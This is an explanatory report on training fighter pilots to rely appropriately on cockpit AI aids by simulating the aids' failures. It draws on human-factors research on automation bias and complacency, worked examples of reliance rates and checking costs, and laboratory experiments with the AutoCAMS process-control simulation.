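# Training fighter pilots for calibrated reliance on AI by simulating its failures

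## What calibrated reliance means for a fighter pilot

Calibrated reliance means accepting an automated aid's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, with as much checking as the risk warrants. The idea comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines, and many of its early cases came from ships, factories and airliners. Fighter pilots are beginning to need it too, because the AI assistants now entering their cockpits give them assessments and recommendations, or fly an aircraft under the pilot's direction, and no such software is right every time. One proposed way to teach calibrated reliance is to make the software err on purpose in a simulator, so that pilots encounter its mistakes before they can kill anyone.

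This problem has already reached flight testing. In Nevada, Lockheed Martin (2026) flew an F-35 with a machine-learning model that identified ambiguous emitters (sources of radar or radio signals) and showed the result on the pilot's display. The company described the test, Project Overwatch, as the first in-flight use of a tactical AI model for that purpose. The Jerusalem Post reported that the pilot still reviews the output and bears full responsibility for the final decision.

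Now suppose a later version also proposes targets. The display marks a contact ahead as a hostile fighter and recommends a shot. If the label is right, the other aircraft will be able to fire in about ten seconds. The pilot can accept the recommendation and shoot, reject it and hold fire, or spend four or five of those seconds checking it, either by asking a controller whether any friendly aircraft is in that area or by comparing the label with data from the jet's other sensors. Accepting a wrong label may bring down a friendly aircraft, while rejecting a right one, or taking too long to check it, may let the enemy shoot first.

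### What the software gives the pilot

Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), define automation as technology that selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes. The outputs that reach a fighter pilot follow roughly the same order, and each stage gives the pilot less opportunity to reconsider.

An alert draws the pilot's attention to something. In August 2025, American pilots consulted an AI "air battle manager" to confirm their flight path and get faster reports of nearby enemy aircraft, according to Semafor's *US fighter pilots try taking directions from AI for the first time* (2025). Ground staff who watch radar normally do that job. A classification, such as the Project Overwatch label, identifies an object, and a recommendation proposes what the pilot should do about it.

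When software executes a manoeuvre, the pilot supervises. In 2025, Centaur, an AI agent built by the German company Helsing, flew Saab's Gripen E fighter through mock long-range combat against a crewed Gripen. TWZ's *Saab’s Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025) reports that Centaur carried out the manoeuvres itself and then cued the test pilot to fire simulated weapons, so one flight combined an executed manoeuvre with a recommendation. Lockheed Martin (2026) reported another American example in August, with AI agents aboard the X-62A, a modified F-16 for experiments. The company argues that delegating such tasks lets pilots give more attention to tactical information.

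A collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) is an uncrewed jet that flies with crewed fighters and uses its own autonomy software to carry out a pilot's orders, so the manoeuvre happens in a different aircraft from the pilot's. In October 2026 an F-22 pilot commanded one, Anduril's YFQ-44A, in flight. ExecutiveGov (2026) reports that the pilot sent broad tactical instructions, which the onboard software interpreted and turned into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. It also gives the US Air Force's goal of 500 combat-ready CCAs by 2032. Unlike a label on a screen, a CCA can misinterpret the pilot's order, or interpret it correctly and execute it badly. A pilot several miles away may be unable to tell these two failures apart for some time.

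### Trust, reliance and their errors

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is a behaviour, in which the person accepts, checks or rejects the aid's output. People tend to rely on automation they trust, but reliance also depends on workload, time pressure and the pilot's confidence in his or her own judgement. A pilot who distrusts a missile-evasion aid may still follow its turn command because there is no time to work out a better turn, while a pilot who trusts a target classifier may override it when the radar picture is clear. A trust questionnaire after the flight would therefore give a misleading picture of how either pilot used the aid.

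Lee and See define calibration as the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do. Trust above that level is overtrust, and trust below it is distrust. They also describe two properties that a single rating cannot capture. Resolution is how finely trust follows differences in capability. A pilot with poor resolution trusts a classifier that is right 70% of the time about as much as one that is right 95% of the time. Functional specificity is how far a person's trust differs between functions, as when a pilot trusts an assistant's reading of emitters but doubts its choice of manoeuvre. The F-35's software can also change between flights, so trust that was calibrated on one sortie may not be on the next. After the Project Overwatch flight, engineers labelled new emitters, retrained the model within minutes and reloaded it for the next flight.

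Complacency is monitoring or checking an automated system less than its risk of error warrants. For example, a pilot who has directed a CCA through forty uneventful sorties might glance at its track only every few minutes, although its orders have become more complicated. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) describes complacency as occurring under multiple-task load, when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention, so idleness is seldom the cause. A fighter cockpit in combat fits those conditions about as well as any workplace does.

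Automation bias is letting an aid's output replace one's own search for information and weighing of it. The pilot in the opening case shows it by reading "hostile" and then either not checking the other sensors or discounting what they show. This bias leads to two kinds of error. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not report it, as when no alert sounds and the pilot overlooks an approaching fighter that is plainly visible on the radar display. A commission error is following a wrong recommendation, as when the pilot fires on a friendly aircraft that the software has labelled as an enemy.

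Militaries have relied on automation both too much and too little. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares the US Army's Patriot missile system with the US Navy's AEGIS combat system. It treats Patriot as a case of bias towards the machine that led to commission errors, and AEGIS as a case in which bias against the machine did harm. It attributes the difference more to the two services' training, procedures and doctrine than to the technology, which gives some reason to think that training can shift reliance, and presumably shift it too far.

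### Scoring reliance with two rates

Over-reliance is accepting an aid's output when it is wrong. Under-reliance is rejecting its output when it is right, or not using a useful aid at all. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called over-reliance on automation "misuse" and neglect of it "disuse." Each error needs its own rate. The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong recommendations the pilot accepts, and the under-reliance rate is the share of right recommendations the pilot rejects.

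Suppose an assistant gives a pilot 100 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 90 are right and 10 are wrong. A pilot who rejects a recommendation chooses the opposite answer, which is right only when the recommendation was wrong. The figures below are invented for illustration.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted, of 90 | 88 | 80 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted, of 10 | 6 | 1 |
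| Over-reliance | 60% | 10% |
| Under-reliance | 2% | 11% |
| Good decisions, of 100 | 92 | 89 |

Before training, the pilot makes 88 good decisions by accepting the AI's recommendations and 4 by rejecting them. After training, the pilot makes 80 by accepting and 9 by rejecting. Over-reliance falls from 60% to 10%, so an instructor who counted only accepted errors would conclude that the training had worked. But the total number of good decisions falls from 92 to 89, slightly below the 90 the pilot would make by accepting every recommendation.

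Training makes the pilot in the example much better at telling good advice from bad, rather than just more suspicious of all of it. The gap between the share of right recommendations accepted and the share of wrong ones accepted widens from 38 percentage points to 79. A pilot who rejected three recommendations in ten at random would make only 66 good decisions in 100. The trained pilot still makes fewer good decisions than before, because right recommendations outnumber wrong ones nine to one, and a small rise in the error rate on the 90 outweighs a large drop on the 10. With a weaker assistant that was right only 80 times in 100, and the same acceptance rates as in the example, training would cut bad decisions from about 14 to about 11. The break-even point is near 85 right in 100.

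That count treats both errors as equally bad, which they rarely are in air combat. Let A be the harm from accepting a wrong recommendation and B the harm from rejecting a right one. The total harm from the pilot's errors is 6A + 2B before training and A + 10B after it, so training reduces the total whenever A is more than 1.6 times B. For a recommendation to shoot, A may be the death of a friendly crew and B a lost opportunity, so most people would put the ratio far above 1.6, and the training would be a clear success. For a recommendation to turn away from an incoming missile, B is larger than A, because a needless turn wastes fuel and position, while ignoring a sound warning may lose the aircraft. If B is five times A, the same change in the pilot's behaviour raises the total harm from 16A to 51A.

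The assumption that rejecting a recommendation reverses the outcome also suits some outputs better than others. It fits "hostile or friendly" but fits manoeuvres badly, because a pilot who rejects a good manoeuvre may choose another good one, and a pilot who rejects a poor one may choose something worse. If half of the wrongly rejected recommendations and nine-tenths of the rightly rejected ones end well, the pilot makes 92.6 good decisions before training and 93.1 after it, so the comparison now slightly favours training.

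Researchers have not settled on one way to measure appropriate reliance on AI advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 papers that measured it through behaviour. Thirteen reported over-reliance and only eight reported under-reliance, so the harm from excessive doubt is more likely to go unrecorded. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, but people can be accurate through luck, or because the aid is usually right, without judging its advice well. The rate of agreement with the aid is no better on its own. In the worked example, agreement falls from 94 to 81, which could happen because the pilot has learned to judge the advice better or has simply become stubborn.

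In a finer method, people decide before they see the advice. Researchers then count how often people abandon a wrong first answer for right advice, and how often they keep a right first answer against wrong advice. This avoids a weakness of the two simple rates, which count a pilot as relying on a correct label even if the pilot had already reached the same conclusion. Twenty of the 22 papers used a version of this method. A simulator could too, but stopping to record a first judgement would change a task in which the advice and the decision come seconds apart, so the two simple rates are probably more practical for cockpit training. Raees and Papangelis also found that 20 of the 22 studies tested lay people or crowd workers. The studies' scoring methods can be adapted to a fighter simulator fairly easily, but the rates they found can't be applied to fighter pilots.

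### Failure injection

Failure injection is deliberately making a simulated aid err during training. Simulator instructors have long done something similar with engines and hydraulics, but gauges and warning lights alert the pilot to a failed engine. A wrong classification looks the same as a right one, so the pilot can discover the error only through verification, which means checking the output against other available information before acting on it.

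Four kinds of failure are easy to build into a scenario. The assistant can miss a threat, staying silent while the pilot's own radar shows a hostile aircraft closing in. This exercises the habit that prevents omission errors. The assistant can also mistake a hostile contact for a friendly one, or the reverse, while another source, such as the controller, has the correct identification. It can give poor tactical advice, such as turning away from one missile battery into the range of another. The designers need to agree beforehand that the advice is poor, since experienced pilots often disagree about tactics. Finally, an uncrewed aircraft can misinterpret an order. For example, when told to screen the northern approach, it flies north and leaves the approach open, and the pilot has to notice this from its track and send a clearer instruction.

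Each scenario has to include some clue that the pilot could notice. A failure that nobody in the cockpit could have detected gives no practice in detection and teaches general doubt instead. The failure rate is harder to set. An assistant that errs once in a hundred recommendations may never err during a short course, so instructors have to make it fail more often than the real one does, and pilots may still expect that higher error rate when they return to the squadron. The type of error also matters. Parasuraman and Riley attributed disuse, the neglect or underuse of automation, commonly to false alarms, which suggests that a syllabus with many false alerts would be the most likely to produce pilots who ignore true ones.

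Telling pilots that the aid can err costs much less than injecting failures in training. A briefing can state the error rate, name the conditions in which the classifier does badly and remind pilots to cross-check. Failure injection makes them act on that information under time pressure, while other tasks compete for their attention, and then shows them the result of having checked or not. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey compared the two approaches directly in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), with people running a simulated industrial process.

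A fair test of this training takes place afterwards, in new scenarios where the pilot has no reason to expect a planted error and most recommendations are right. It also needs many trials, because with ten wrong recommendations per pilot, one different choice changes that pilot's over-reliance rate by ten percentage points. Studies should measure how many fewer wrong recommendations pilots accept after the training, and how many more right ones they reject, when the failure or task is new or the test takes place in a later month.

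## Why meeting a failure in training might change later reliance

Failure injection can work only if people adjust how they use an aid based on what they have seen it do. Psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology built a series of experiments on this idea, and *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) describes the adjustment as two feedback loops.

### Two feedback loops

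Correct advice drives one loop. Each time the aid is right, the user trusts it a little more, and after enough repetitions puts less effort into cross-checking it. Because a reliable aid is nearly always right, the user saves effort and usually sees no harm, so checks even less. Reichenbach and colleagues compare this to "learned carelessness," a concept from earlier work by Luedtke and Moebus. Errors drive the other loop, in which the user sees the aid fail, trusts it less and checks it more.

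People learn to skip precautions in this way even without automation. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on the use of that word in accident investigations, describes a 2015 railway near miss at Bessacarr, near Doncaster. A track team had walked back from its work site without incident while trains were running. After lunch, they assumed they could safely do it again.

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, the same Berlin authors, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), expected the error loop to be much stronger than the other loop. They cited earlier research in which a single failure considerably lowered operators' trust, and their own experiment with engineering students supported this expectation.

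The error loop starts only when the user finds out that the aid was wrong. In the Berlin simulation, a red alarm stayed on after a wrong repair, so the students knew the aid had been wrong. A fighter pilot who acts on a wrong label may not learn of the error until the debriefing, or may never learn of it, and will meanwhile count it as a success. In operational flying, unnoticed errors therefore help strengthen the trusting loop. In a simulator, the instructor knows whether each recommendation is correct and can show the pilot every mistake, which may be the best theoretical reason for training there.

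The loops predict that a pilot who has met a failure will check more, but we can't tell from them how much checking is enough, or whether the pilot will also start to reject good advice.

### When a check is worth its cost

Let p be the pilot's believed chance that a recommendation is wrong, d the chance that a check exposes the error, L the cost of acting on it, and c the cost of the check in time and attention. Acting without a check costs p × L on average. Checking first costs c, plus p × (1 − d) × L for the errors that the check fails to expose. The pilot should therefore check when

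p × d × L > c.

Other researchers have used similar rules. *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, an expected-value analysis in NASA's archive, compares a human with a machine at detecting failures, counting false alarms as well as misses. A check can also produce false alarms. If it makes a right recommendation look wrong with probability f, and the pilot loses B by rejecting a right recommendation, then (1 − p) × f × B should be added to c on the right-hand side. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a model of office work, also counts the effort of redoing a task after the worker catches an error. In a cockpit, L should therefore include only the harm that the pilot can still avoid once the check has exposed the error.

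Checking every label can be the wrong policy even when an AI aid makes a fair number of mistakes. In an invented example, an aid labels 100 contacts in a sortie and gets 5% of them wrong. Checking a label takes 5 seconds of the pilot's attention and catches 80% of errors. Eighty of the contacts are far away, and acting on a wrong label for one of them wastes 20 seconds. The other 20 affect a decision to shoot, and the pilot would give up 2,000 seconds of attention to avoid a mistake on one of them.

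| Policy | Cost of checking | Expected cost of errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | 0 | 2,080 | 2,080 |
| Check every label | 500 | 416 | 916 |
| Check only labels that bear on a shot | 100 | 480 | 580 |

For a distant contact, p × d × L is 0.05 × 0.8 × 20, or 0.8 seconds, well below the 5 seconds a check takes. For a shot, it is 80 seconds. On average, the pilot who checks every label catches four of the five wrong ones and the selective pilot catches fewer than one, but the selective pilot still does better overall. An instructor who scored them by errors caught would rank the worse pilot higher.

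Moray and Inagaki (2000) made a similar argument about monitoring in general. An operator with several things to watch should check each only some of the time, and will miss some failures even with the best possible schedule. A missed failure therefore does not prove complacency, because proving it requires comparing the operator's monitoring with the best schedule. Aerossurance quotes their warning that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design."

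*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* attempts that comparison for a flight simulation with one automated task. The model's developers applied it to data from an earlier experiment and found that people using constantly reliable automation monitored it inefficiently at first but improved over time, which would be unexpected if growing complacency explained their poor results. The model also implies that the best monitoring schedule does not depend on how reliable the automation is. That conflicts with the checking rule, in which a smaller p justifies fewer checks, perhaps because deciding how often to glance at a running system is a different task from deciding whether to verify one recommendation.

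There is some evidence that people check less when checking takes more effort. The students in the study by Manzey and colleagues verified simple diagnoses almost completely, but did less when verification also required them to intervene in the system. Some students also opened all the data that contradicted a wrong diagnosis and accepted it anyway, apparently without taking in what they saw, so the check did them almost no good. Training that only persuades pilots to look more often would not fix this.

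Orders to a CCA need a further adjustment, because the aircraft carries them out in steps and an early mistake can spoil the later ones. If each of ten steps goes right 95% of the time, the whole order goes right only about 60% of the time. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) models this problem for software agents doing tasks such as shopping and image editing. When each step is right 70% of the time or less, the model has the user confirm nearly every step. In its simulations, the best-placed checks were only slightly better than the same number placed at random.

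### Learning how often the aid errs

The simplest account of failure training is that it changes *p*, the error rate the pilot expects from the AI. A standard model of such learning represents the pilot's belief as a beta distribution, Beta(*a*, *b*), as if the pilot remembered *a* errors and *b* correct recommendations. The expected error rate is *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*). Each new error adds one to *a*, and each correct recommendation adds one to *b*.

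A pilot whose starting belief about the assistant's error rate is Beta(1, 19) expects an error rate of 5%. After ten training trials with two failures, the belief becomes Beta(3, 27), and the expected rate rises to 10%. If the assistant then gives 100 correct recommendations, the belief becomes Beta(3, 127), and the expected rate falls to 2.3%. A pilot with the same starting belief who instead saw 110 correct recommendations and no failures would expect 0.8%.

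The table below varies the number of failures in the ten training trials. The last column applies the checking rule to a label of medium importance, where acting on an error loses 400 seconds, and a check again takes 5 seconds and exposes four errors in five. Checking then saves time on average when p is above 1.6%.

| Failures in ten training trials | Expected error rate after training | After 100 more correct recommendations | Correct recommendations until the pilot stops checking |
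|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3% | 0.8% | 34 |
| 1 | 6.7% | 1.5% | 98 |
| 2 | 10% | 2.3% | 162 |
| 5 | 20% | 4.6% | 354 |

The training error rate matters a great deal because each extra failure keeps the pilot checking for another 64 recommendations. A pilot who gets dozens of labels in a sortie could use up the benefit of two failures within a few flights. The benefit lasts much longer for labels that bear on a shot, where the threshold is only 0.3%, but even there pilots eventually stop checking if they find no further errors.

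The arithmetic also explains why one error outweighs one success, even if people are not especially sensitive to bad news. One failure raises the expected error rate from 5% to 9.5%, while one success lowers it only to 4.8%. After a failure, it takes 19 correct recommendations to get back to 5%. The Berlin students needed about 20 before their trust ratings had made up for an early failure, though the two figures are close partly because of the starting belief chosen here.

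When there is no time to check, a higher p leads the pilot to reject more correct recommendations. The pilot then has to accept or reject outright, and rejecting is better when p × A is greater than (1 − p) × B, where A and B are again the harms of a wrong acceptance and a wrong rejection. If p is 5%, the pilot should reject only if A is more than 19 times B. If p is 10%, A has to be only more than nine times B. Training that raises p from 5% to 10% therefore makes the pilot reject some recommendations that he or she would have accepted before. Nine in ten of these will be right if the pilot's new belief is accurate, and 19 in 20 will be right if the true error rate is still 5%.

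This account has a serious weakness as a description of pilots, who know that instructors plant the errors. A pilot who reasons well should treat a staged failure as evidence about the syllabus and almost no evidence about the real assistant, so p should barely change. If failure training changes behaviour anyway, pilots either fail to make that distinction or learn something other than a rate.

### Learning where the aid errs

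On the rival account, failures teach pilots where and how an aid errs. Suppose a classifier is wrong once in 100 contacts overall, but 5 of every 100 contacts are jamming their opponents' radar, and it is wrong about 15% of these. It is wrong about once in 380 of the others. Using the times from the last table, a pilot who knows only the overall error rate of 1% should never check, and will lose 400 seconds per 100 contacts to errors. A pilot who has become suspicious of the classifier in general and checks every contact loses 580 seconds in total. One who checks only the jamming contacts spends 25 seconds on checks, catches 60% of the errors and loses 185 seconds in total.

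In this example, knowing where the errors lie helps more than any adjustment to a single p. It would also improve resolution in Lee and See's sense, which a general increase in suspicion would not. The pilot may learn to recognize a wrong label by comparing it with the radar data, which raises d.

The two accounts differ on whether briefing pilots about failures works as well as simulating them. If pilots learn only a rate, an instructor can state it. A credible briefing that the classifier errs once in ten should move p at least as far as ten simulated trials, which are a very small sample. If pilots learn where and how the aid errs, a bare warning that it can be wrong should do little, and a briefing that names jamming as the weak spot should do more. Practice should then also teach pilots to recognise the contradiction and make the comparison within a few seconds, which is hard to teach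 in words. Simulated failures should also have more effect than briefings through the feedback loops, because experience drives those loops. In the Berlin experiment, every student heard beforehand that the aid was imperfect and needed checking, yet those who met an early failure still checked more than the others.

The accounts also make different predictions about new kinds of failure. A pilot with a higher general p should check every sort of output more carefully, including sorts that never failed in training. That would help with failures the syllabus didn't anticipate, but it would waste effort on functions that work well. A pilot who has learned specific weaknesses should be little better prepared for new ones. Practice at spotting false "hostile" labels, for example, teaches nothing about a CCA that misinterprets an order. Threats that the aid misses are a problem on either account,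 because there is no recommendation to check. The pilot has to keep scanning the radar display without a prompt, and practice with wrong labels may not build that habit.

A pilot's belief about how often the assistant errs should fade with use, as in the table, but not with time away. A pilot who doesn't use the assistant for six months should return with the same p. Knowledge of where the assistant errs should survive a long run of correct labels in easy conditions, because those labels give no information about how it performs under jamming. Pilots could still forget this knowledge, though, and it becomes false when engineers retrain the software. A study of retention would therefore need to record how much pilots used the assistant between training and test, as well as how many weeks passed.

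The Berlin results fit the frequency account poorly here, because the students who met an early failure kept checking almost everything even after their trust ratings had recovered. They may have learned a routine that need not depend on estimating the error rate. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) presents a computer model that explains learning through networks of simple units. The model reproduces both the basic complacency effect and the effect of periodically returning control to the operator, which suggests that returning control could maintain checking without staged errors. Because the model was fitted to known findings, it needs testing on new ones. The evidence that the students' checking would last is also limited, since the experimental session lasted about two hours. Manzey and colleagues point out that such effects usually develop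 over months and years in real work.

### Realistic or instructive failure rates

If an assistant errs once in 100 recommendations, two pilots in three would finish a course of 40 recommendations without meeting an error, and a pilot would need about 300 to have a 95% chance of meeting one. Instructors therefore need to inflate the error rate, which raises the objection that they are teaching something untrue about the aid.

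The objection is strongest if pilots learn only an error rate, because the training then works by making them overestimate it. A pilot who met five failures in ten trials would expect a 20% error rate from an assistant whose actual rate is 1%. For the label of middling importance, this pilot would spend 5 seconds on each check to save an average of 3.2 seconds. Telling the pilot that the course exaggerates the error rate would correct the overestimate but also remove the benefit of the training.

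When an AI recommends evasion, too much suspicion could easily be more dangerous than too little. A defender of inflated error rates can still argue that it is generally safer to err towards suspicion, using the model in *Counting the Bandages* (2026). In that model, a worker who underestimates the error rate by a factor m suffers a loss proportional to m − 1 − ln m. If the same formula holds for overestimates, with 1/m in place of m, believing the rate to be three times too low causes about twice the loss of believing it to be three times too high. But the model concerns the time workers save by using AI, and an office worker loses about as much from each extra minute of checking as from the one before. If a missile is on its way, the fifth second a pilot spends checking may be far more dangerous than the first.

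The dilemma is milder if pilots learn in which conditions the aid errs. Instructors can fill the course with difficult conditions while keeping the error rate within each one realistic. For example, the classifier described above would make about six errors on forty contacts that are all jamming. Instructors can also tell pilots that such contacts are far rarer in real flying without making the training less useful.

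That solution depends on knowing the assistant's weak spots before the pilots meet them. Developers can find some in test data, but an opponent will look for others and has no reason to reveal them before a war. Training can protect pilots against those unknown weaknesses only by making them more suspicious in general, which also makes them doubt the assistant's correct recommendations.

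## Laboratory experiments that put automation failures into training

The most direct evidence on failure injection comes from a series of simulated-spacecraft experiments, published from 2006 onwards by the Berlin psychologists who proposed the two feedback loops. They exposed some participants to an automated aid's errors early on and only warned others that errors could occur. They then planted further errors and recorded who caught them. The participants were mostly engineering students, and the groups were small.

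### The AutoCAMS task

The simulation, AutoCAMS, grew out of a program that Hockey and colleagues wrote to study how stress affects complex work. Its five subsystems keep conditions in a space cabin's air, such as oxygen, pressure and temperature, within limits, normally without human help. Occasionally a valve leaks or sticks, or a sensor fails. The operator has to notice the fault, work out its cause and choose the matching repair from a menu. The repair takes 60 seconds, during which the operator controls the faulty subsystem by hand.

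An automated aid called AFIRA raises an alarm, names the fault and lists the steps to take. The version that the 88 students used also carried out those steps once the operator confirmed the diagnosis. As side tasks, the operator has to write down the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that appears once or twice a minute at unpredictable moments.

An operator can check a diagnosis against the same tank levels, flow rates and history graphs that an unaided person would use. Each reading stays hidden until the operator clicks on it, then appears for ten seconds. This is inconvenient for the operator, but it lets researchers see from the log of mouse clicks which data each person opened and when.

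The researchers worked out in advance which checks a person would need to confirm or refute each diagnosis. The simplest faults need two readings, harder ones need three or four, and the hardest need two readings and two test interventions that separate rival explanations. The checking score is the share of these checks that the operator makes between the alarm and the repair order, so an operator who opens three of four required readings scores 0.75. The list of required checks is the standard of best checking that Moray and Inagaki called for.

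Scores from different experiments are hard to compare. Bahner and colleagues counted every reading relevant to a diagnosis, while Manzey and colleagues relied mainly on the smaller set that was strictly necessary, so students who scored 60% in one experiment may have been about as careful as students who scored 92% in another. The scores also count any reading a student opened, even if the student did not understand it.

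The researchers separately measured students' vigilance while the aid was silent by counting their clicks per minute in the two minutes before each fault. A student made an omission error if the aid missed a fault and the student did not report it before a reading passed its outermost limit. A student made a commission error by ordering the repair that the aid's wrong diagnosis called for.

### Protection against one kind of failure

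In an early laboratory experiment, 24 people practised with a diagnostic aid. Some were given wrong diagnoses during practice, and the others were only told that the aid could fail. In the test that followed, the first group opened more of the data before accepting a diagnosis. Manzey and colleagues report that about 21% of all participants, or five people, still accepted a wrong one. That is too few to show whether the training also prevented mistakes. If the two groups were equal in size, chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as four to one about a third of the time.

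People who had experienced wrong diagnoses did not monitor the system any more closely when the aid gave no alarm. This led Bahner and colleagues to suspect that people judge an aid's alarms and its diagnoses separately. They designed a second experiment to test whether experiencing alarm failures would also fail to make people check diagnoses more closely.

Twenty-four engineering students took part, but the analysis covered 23 because one ignored the instructions. On the first day they learned to find and repair faults without the aid. On the second day they practised with it on ten faults, after hearing that it could fail and that they should cross-check it. The aid caught all ten faults for one group and missed two for the other. Students wrote down each fault they noticed, and the experimenter told them after each 20-minute unit how well they had done, so nobody in the second group could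 overlook the misses. That group's training therefore combined failures with prompt feedback, much as a simulator instructor would.

The test followed immediately, lasted 100 minutes and included 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth, handled the next two, missed the thirteenth and gave a wrong diagnosis for the fourteenth.

During the quiet periods, the students who had experienced misses requested about 19 readings a minute, compared with about 14 for the students who had only heard a warning. At the tenth fault, 18.2% of the students who had experienced misses made an omission error, compared with 80% of the warned group. At the thirteenth fault, the rates were 18.2% and 22.2%.

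These percentages come from very few people. The 18.2% is two of 11 students. The warned group had 12 students, but 80% and 22.2% fit eight of ten and two of nine, so the researchers evidently left some students out of each count. One student more or less would change any of these rates by about ten percentage points. The difference at the tenth fault is too large to attribute to chance, but its size is very uncertain. Two of 11 is compatible with a true rate from 2% to 52%, and eight of ten with a true rate from 44% to 97%.

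At the thirteenth fault, the trained students did just as well as before, and the warned students had caught up after a single miss. The gap closed because the warned students had learned on the job what the others had learned in practice, not because the training had worn off. The benefit of the training was that the first miss came when it had no consequences. This might matter little in a factory, where most faults are recoverable, but it could matter a great deal for a pilot whose first missed threat may be a missile.

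At the fourteenth fault, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 17 of the 23 students (74%) ordered the repair it called for. They came almost equally from the two groups. By then the aid had failed to raise an alarm twice in the test, and for half of the students twice more in practice. These missed alarms had not made the students check its diagnoses more carefully, and both groups had checked about 60% of the relevant readings. Careful checking did protect people. The students who caught the wrong diagnosis had checked 89% of the relevant readings over the first nine faults, compared with 49% for those who accepted it.

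This would be expected if people estimate an aid's error rate separately for each of its functions. The students who met two misses in ten faults also saw eight correct diagnoses. In the belief model from the last section, with a starting estimate of 5%, their expected rate of misses would rise to 10%, but their expected rate of wrong diagnoses would fall to 3.6%. For the warned students, who saw ten correct diagnoses, the expected rate of wrong diagnoses would fall to 3.3%. In this model, the two groups therefore had almost the same reason to accept the fourteenth diagnosis. If people kept a single estimate of the aid's quality, the misses would have made the trained students more careful about everything, which did not happen.

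Earlier researchers disagreed on this point. Muir and Moray (1996) had found that distrust spreads from one function of a system to another. Meyer (2004), writing about warning systems, distinguished people's responses to an alarm from their responses when there is none, and others disputed whether the two are independent. Bahner and colleagues consider it desirable that their students distinguished between functions, because an operator who can tell a weak function from a sound one can rely on the aid more appropriately. But training then has to include failures of every function. A fighter syllabus that simulated only missed threats might teach pilots to scan the radar display but leave them just as ready to fire on a friendly aircraft that the AI has labeled "hostile".

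All of these tests took place on the same day as the practice. In a later experiment with 45 people and a similar process-control simulation, the test came a week after the practice. The participants trained for three and a half hours with an aid that either worked perfectly, misdiagnosed faults or missed them (about 15 people for each version if the groups were equal). In the three-hour test, everyone encountered both a misdiagnosis and a miss.

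Misdiagnoses caused far more operator errors than misses did. People who had trained with the miss-prone aid and then received a misdiagnosis showed very high automation bias, and this was the same combination that misled the Berlin students. An aid that sometimes stays silent but is always right when it gives a diagnosis may teach people to believe its diagnoses. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues likewise found in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* that wrong advice harmed accuracy much more than missing advice did.

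The three kinds of training also produced different levels of trust, but these differences disappeared during the test session, so a trust questionnaire given then might have failed to identify the people most at risk. If fighter instructors have time for only a few injected failures, these findings suggest using wrong labels and wrong recommendations rather than missed threats, provided ordinary training already keeps pilots scanning.

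### An early failure among 88 students

The largest of the Berlin experiments tested how long the effect of a single failure lasts. Reichenbach and colleagues reported it first, and Manzey and colleagues published a fuller account in 2012. The researchers trained 88 engineering students to run AutoCAMS by hand and required them to pass a 45-minute test before taking part. All the students then tried the aid in a short practice session in which it made no errors. The researchers told them that the aid was reliable but not perfect and warned them to check every diagnosis before confirming it.

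The researchers randomly assigned the students to four groups of 22. The aid misdiagnosed the first fault of the working session for two groups and diagnosed it correctly for the other two. Within each pair, one group then saw five correct diagnoses and the other saw 20 before the aid gave the wrong diagnosis that served as the test. The researchers told every student to expect five half-hour blocks so that no one could guess when the end was near.

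| Students who accepted the final wrong diagnosis | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 (20.4%) |
| Failure at the start | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 (4.5%) |

The totals favour early failure, but the evidence is not strong. If early failure had no effect, a split at least as uneven as nine to two would occur in about one in 20 experiments. With one more error among the students who had experienced a failure, the chance of a split at least that uneven would rise to about one in eight.

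Nearly all the difference in errors lies in the shorter condition. After five correct diagnoses the count is six to none. After 20 it is three to two, which is no evidence of protection. The groups are too small for the error counts to show whether the protection faded or lasted, so the case for a lasting effect depends on the checking scores from the two longer sessions. Students who had met the early failure checked 97.4% of the necessary items throughout, against 92.0% for the others.

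Despite the extra checking, the time from alarm to decision did not differ reliably between the two groups.

The table also shows that, among students with no earlier failure, those who had seen 20 correct diagnoses made half as many errors as those who had seen five. The theory predicts the opposite, because a run of correct diagnoses should make students careless. The difference may be chance, but the checking scores did not fall reliably over the session either. The trusting loop did appear in the students' trust ratings, which rose over the first three blocks.

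The practice session was free of errors, so the experiment tested a failure early in service rather than in training. The students therefore had every reason to treat the early error as representative of the aid's performance. The experiment did not measure how much of the effect would remain in pilots who know that instructors plant the errors.

### Three routes to a commission error

Checking more helps only if people take in what they find, and some students in another experiment by the Berlin group did not. The experiment, the first of two that Manzey and colleagues describe, put 56 students in four equal groups. Three groups used different versions of the aid, and the fourth worked without one. The aided students had received the usual warning, and the aid made no errors until it misdiagnosed a fault near the end. Eighteen of the 42 aided students accepted the wrong diagnosis, and 11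 of those 18 had opened every reading that contradicted it.

The click log showed that, while the aid was working well, students who later caught the error spent about as long on each reading as those who missed it. When the diagnosis was wrong, the students who caught the error slowed down sharply, presumably because something did not fit, while the others kept to their usual pace.

To find out what such people had noticed, the researchers added an interview to the experiment with 88 students. The simulation stopped as soon as a student accepted or rejected the final diagnosis. The student then had to state what the aid had diagnosed, which readings he or she had opened, and how the critical readings related to each other. The researchers used the answers to sort the 11 students who had accepted the wrong diagnosis by how they had come to accept it.

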